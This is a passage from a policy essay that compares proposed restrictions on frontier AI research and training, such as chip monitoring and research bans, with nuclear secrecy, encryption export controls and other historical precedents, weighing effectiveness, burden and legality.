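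Governments therefore have a point of control that the NSA never had, which makes restricting frontier training more effective than the cryptography precedent would imply. It is also less burdensome, because officials can limit large training runs without reading anyone's papers.

Nuclear inspection is a partial model for monitoring machine learning. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors watch data centres in a similar way, but these inspectors would also have to establish what the chips were calculating. One method would be to connect the chips with slow cables. With the algorithms of 2025, training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does, so slow cables would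 prevent training but still allow finished models to run. Better ways of spreading training across distant chips could defeat this method.

Chips are also easier to hide than uranium, since they give off no radiation. AI Frontiers cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China and expects Chinese manufacturers to catch up eventually. But AI chips usually have a working life of only a few years, which helps inspectors because a smuggled stock soon loses its value, while enriched uranium does not.

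The biggest difference is that the number of chips needed to train a model of a given capability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the treaty's upper limit. If algorithms improved threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about eight months after one year of progress, 27 days after three years and three days after five. The amount of fissile material a bomb needs does not shrink like this. Chip controls would therefore resemble uranium controls at first but, unless algorithms stopped improving, would come to resemble encryption controls.

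Machine learning methods also spread quickly. Centrifuge technology took decades to reach some countries, partly because engineers had to master difficult machinery. A published training method requires no such machinery except chips. When weights are published, users can download the finished model instead of training it, an option with no nuclear equivalent.

AI Frontiers adds that open models which quickly follow the closed ones may be good enough for most business, criminal and military uses, so officials could not limit those uses by controlling a few leading companies. If rivals can match a restricted method within a year or so, the restriction delays them much less than the centrifuge agreement of 1960 may have, but the harm to research lasts as long as the rule does. Practical experience of running very large training projects probably spreads more slowly than papers, as centrifuge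 engineering did, so secrecy about it might last longer.

### Attack and defence

Encryption, unlike a bomb design, protects the ordinary people who use it, so the export rules of the 1990s left web users exposed years later. An AI model that finds flaws in software helps an attacker break in, but it also helps the owner repair the flaws first. Restricting such models therefore does more harm than the nuclear precedent suggests, though it may do less than restricting encryption, which has fewer uses in an attack.

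Scher and colleagues doubt that defenders would keep up with attackers. They accept that it may eventually be possible to secure all critical computer systems, but expect a period in which attackers have capable models and the repairs are unfinished. Against some threats, such as biological weapons, defence may never be practical. This is a good argument for giving defenders access to models before the public, but a weaker one for stopping research, since defenders need research too.

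ITPro Today's *AI vs. Nuclear Weapons* reports that Francesca Rossi, who led IBM's work on AI ethics, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, similarly accepted rules for products but thought that restricting research could make AI less safe. Their employers had an interest in lightly regulated research, but the argument does not depend on that interest. The weakness of the Japanese cipher FEAL is a historical example.

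### Models that do research

AI models can help build better AI models. Nothing similar happened in nuclear research or cryptography, because uranium and ciphers can't do research. Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that some major technology companies already claimed that models wrote a substantial fraction of their code. They also cited independent experts whose median dates for the automation of AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. Both the company claims and the forecasts deserve some caution.

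This prospect weakens one assumption behind MIRI's draft. Scher and colleagues would let people go on using existing models, partly because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They acknowledge that if models could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control how people use them as well as how companies train them. Monitoring use would be more invasive than monitoring training and would affect ordinary programmers as well as AI laboratories, so the restriction would be more burdensome than either precedent suggests.

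Restricting research would probably be less effective in machine learning than in nuclear physics or cryptography, at least if it relies on controlling people and papers. The draft treaty depends on interviews and whistleblowers to reveal forbidden research, but if models did most of the work on a project, there would be fewer people to question. The project's managers would also depend less on other scientists' publications. And models could speed up the independent rediscovery of a result that officials had withheld by trying many ideas close to it.

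If AI systems automated research, controlling chips would become a more effective way to restrict it, because those systems need data centres, whereas a theoretical physicist in 1946 could work with a pencil. Models might also ease the shortage of expert reviewers by helping officials review papers, if officials could trust the models' assessments.

### Unsettled law

American courts never settled whether nuclear ideas can be "born secret" or how far the constitution protects source code, because the government backed down in the main cases before a final ruling. Vermeer's RAND study, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), concludes from the encryption disputes that free speech protections make the legal basis for controlling information doubtful, and that governments could face the same problem with open AI models.

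The warning is fair, but the cases leave the government more room than it implies. The court in Junger's case said national security could sometimes outweigh the protection of code. Judges might also treat a file of weights differently from a research paper, because people don't read weights to learn an idea. Limits on chips or training raise fewer questions about speech, because they govern what people do.

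A ban on publishing machine learning research would be easier to overturn in court than the Atomic Energy Act's long survival suggests, but harder than the encryption cases might suggest. The uncertainty would make the ban more burdensome, since researchers and companies would have to plan around a rule that a court might strike down.

### How a precedent can settle the argument

Nuclear and cryptography precedents lead to opposite conclusions about whether a company should publish the weights of a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Someone reasoning from nuclear history would keep the weights secret until officials had cleared them, because nobody can recall them once they are published. Someone reasoning from cryptography would publish them, because foreigners will soon build something similar and defenders need the tool. The first conclusion depends on the danger being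 grave and control working, and the second depends on control failing and wide access making people safer, all of which are in dispute.

*AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of 55 comparisons used for AI, describes a 2011 experiment on how metaphors affect policy preferences. People who read about crime as a "beast" favoured policing and punishment more than people who read about it as a "virus", though majorities of both groups preferred policing.

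In a talk favouring restriction, Scher said that banning AI research is "only a little crazy", since the American government already forbids some kinds of research. This precedent shows that a government can pass such a law, but not that the law would work in a field this large. Scher himself called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

LeCun made the opposite mistake by comparing a whole technology with one weapon. He called the nuclear comparison "ridiculous" because AI makes people smarter, whereas nuclear weapons are designed to wipe out cities. But nuclear physics also produced power stations and medical treatments, and it looks much more like AI than a warhead does. AI Frontiers rejects the nuclear comparison more carefully, then recommends bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization as models. These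 comparisons also assume that AI is a product whose risks ordinary regulators can manage.

Vermeer more usefully bases the choice of precedent on the features of the technology. He finds nuclear controls relevant if AI poses severe risks, needs large resources and depends on physical things that officials can monitor. If AI is dangerous but cheap to develop, he warns against repeating the encryption controls and looks to genetic engineering as a precedent instead. Frontier training fits the first description today and small models come closer to the second, so a government might reasonably use a different precedent for each.

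### The cases people remember

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Meet the Bulletin's new editor-in-chief, Sharon Weinberger* (2024) recalls that when policymakers tried to understand generative AI, "the obvious analogue was nuclear weapons". An analogue can be obvious because it is famous. People remember nuclear secrecy because of the bomb, and encryption controls because researchers fought them and largely won, but hardly anyone remembers the thousands of patent secrecy orders still in force.

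The forgotten cases could make restrictions look either better or worse. A restriction would attract little attention if it worked and harmed few people, or if it stopped a line of research before the field had enough researchers to complain.

Studies of precedent also have a selection problem. Hatz finds that nuclear history is useful even where AI differs from it, because it supplies concepts, warnings and ambitious proposals. But she selected works that used nuclear history to make recommendations, so their authors had already decided it was worth using. Vermeer chose his four technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, describes the debate over nuclear parallels as sometimes "too narrow or overly selective".

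Other precedents fit machine learning better on particular points. With recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, the researchers themselves warned of the risks, as many AI researchers have. Leading biologists paused some experiments in 1974, and the next year about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on restrictions under which the work could resume. Vermeer attributes this success to a fairly small community that agreed about the risks. AI researchers have no such agreement, and he notes that even many signatories of a 2023 call for a pause promptly ignored it. Pathogen research is a closer match where the same work serves both attack and defence, because an experiment that shows how a virus could spread more easily may help both a vaccine designer and a terrorist. Chemical weapons controls are the best guide to regulating a large private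 industry. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals partly by how much civilian use they have and controls those with the least use most strictly. But inspectors can identify a molecule with a laboratory test, and no such test exists for a dangerous algorithm.

### What carries over

| Feature | Nuclear research | Cryptography | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of restriction | Keep a lead while building weapons | Keep foreign messages readable | Keep a lead, or stop everyone |
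| Researchers and money | Few at first, mostly government money | A few dozen academics, later a software industry | Tens of thousands, with companies paying for frontier models |
| Recognising danger | Fairly easy by subject, harder for single results | Hard before publication | Hard, with no known threshold |
| Physical bottleneck | Fissile material | None | Advanced chips, but fewer each year |
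| Spread | Years or decades for engineering | Immediate once in print | Fast for methods, immediate for published weights |
| Protection for users | Hardly any | Strong | Some, but also useful to attackers |
| Technology does its own research | No | No | Partly |
| Law | No appeals ruling on born secret | Some protection for code, no final ruling on licences | Untested for weights and research bans |

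The lesson that depends least on these features is that a restriction needs clear limits. The Atomic Energy Commission's lists of open subjects helped physicists continue their work, while Daniel Bernstein lost hundreds of hours to rules he could not interpret. Unclear rules would cause the same difficulty for a machine learning researcher whether the government wanted to keep a lead or stop everyone.

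Restrictions on knowledge have also tended to delay its spread rather than control it permanently, even where a physical bottleneck helped. AI Frontiers makes this point about chip export controls and adds that the government then has to decide how to use that time. A worldwide halt could achieve more than delay only if every country complied, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a vast biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. Supporters of a halt therefore also need a plan for the years it gains.

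The case for letting independent critics see restricted work rests on weaker evidence, mainly the judgement of the laser fusion reviewers and the failure of the FEAL cipher. The argument still applies to machine learning because the companies that know the most about a frontier model also have the most money at stake in it.
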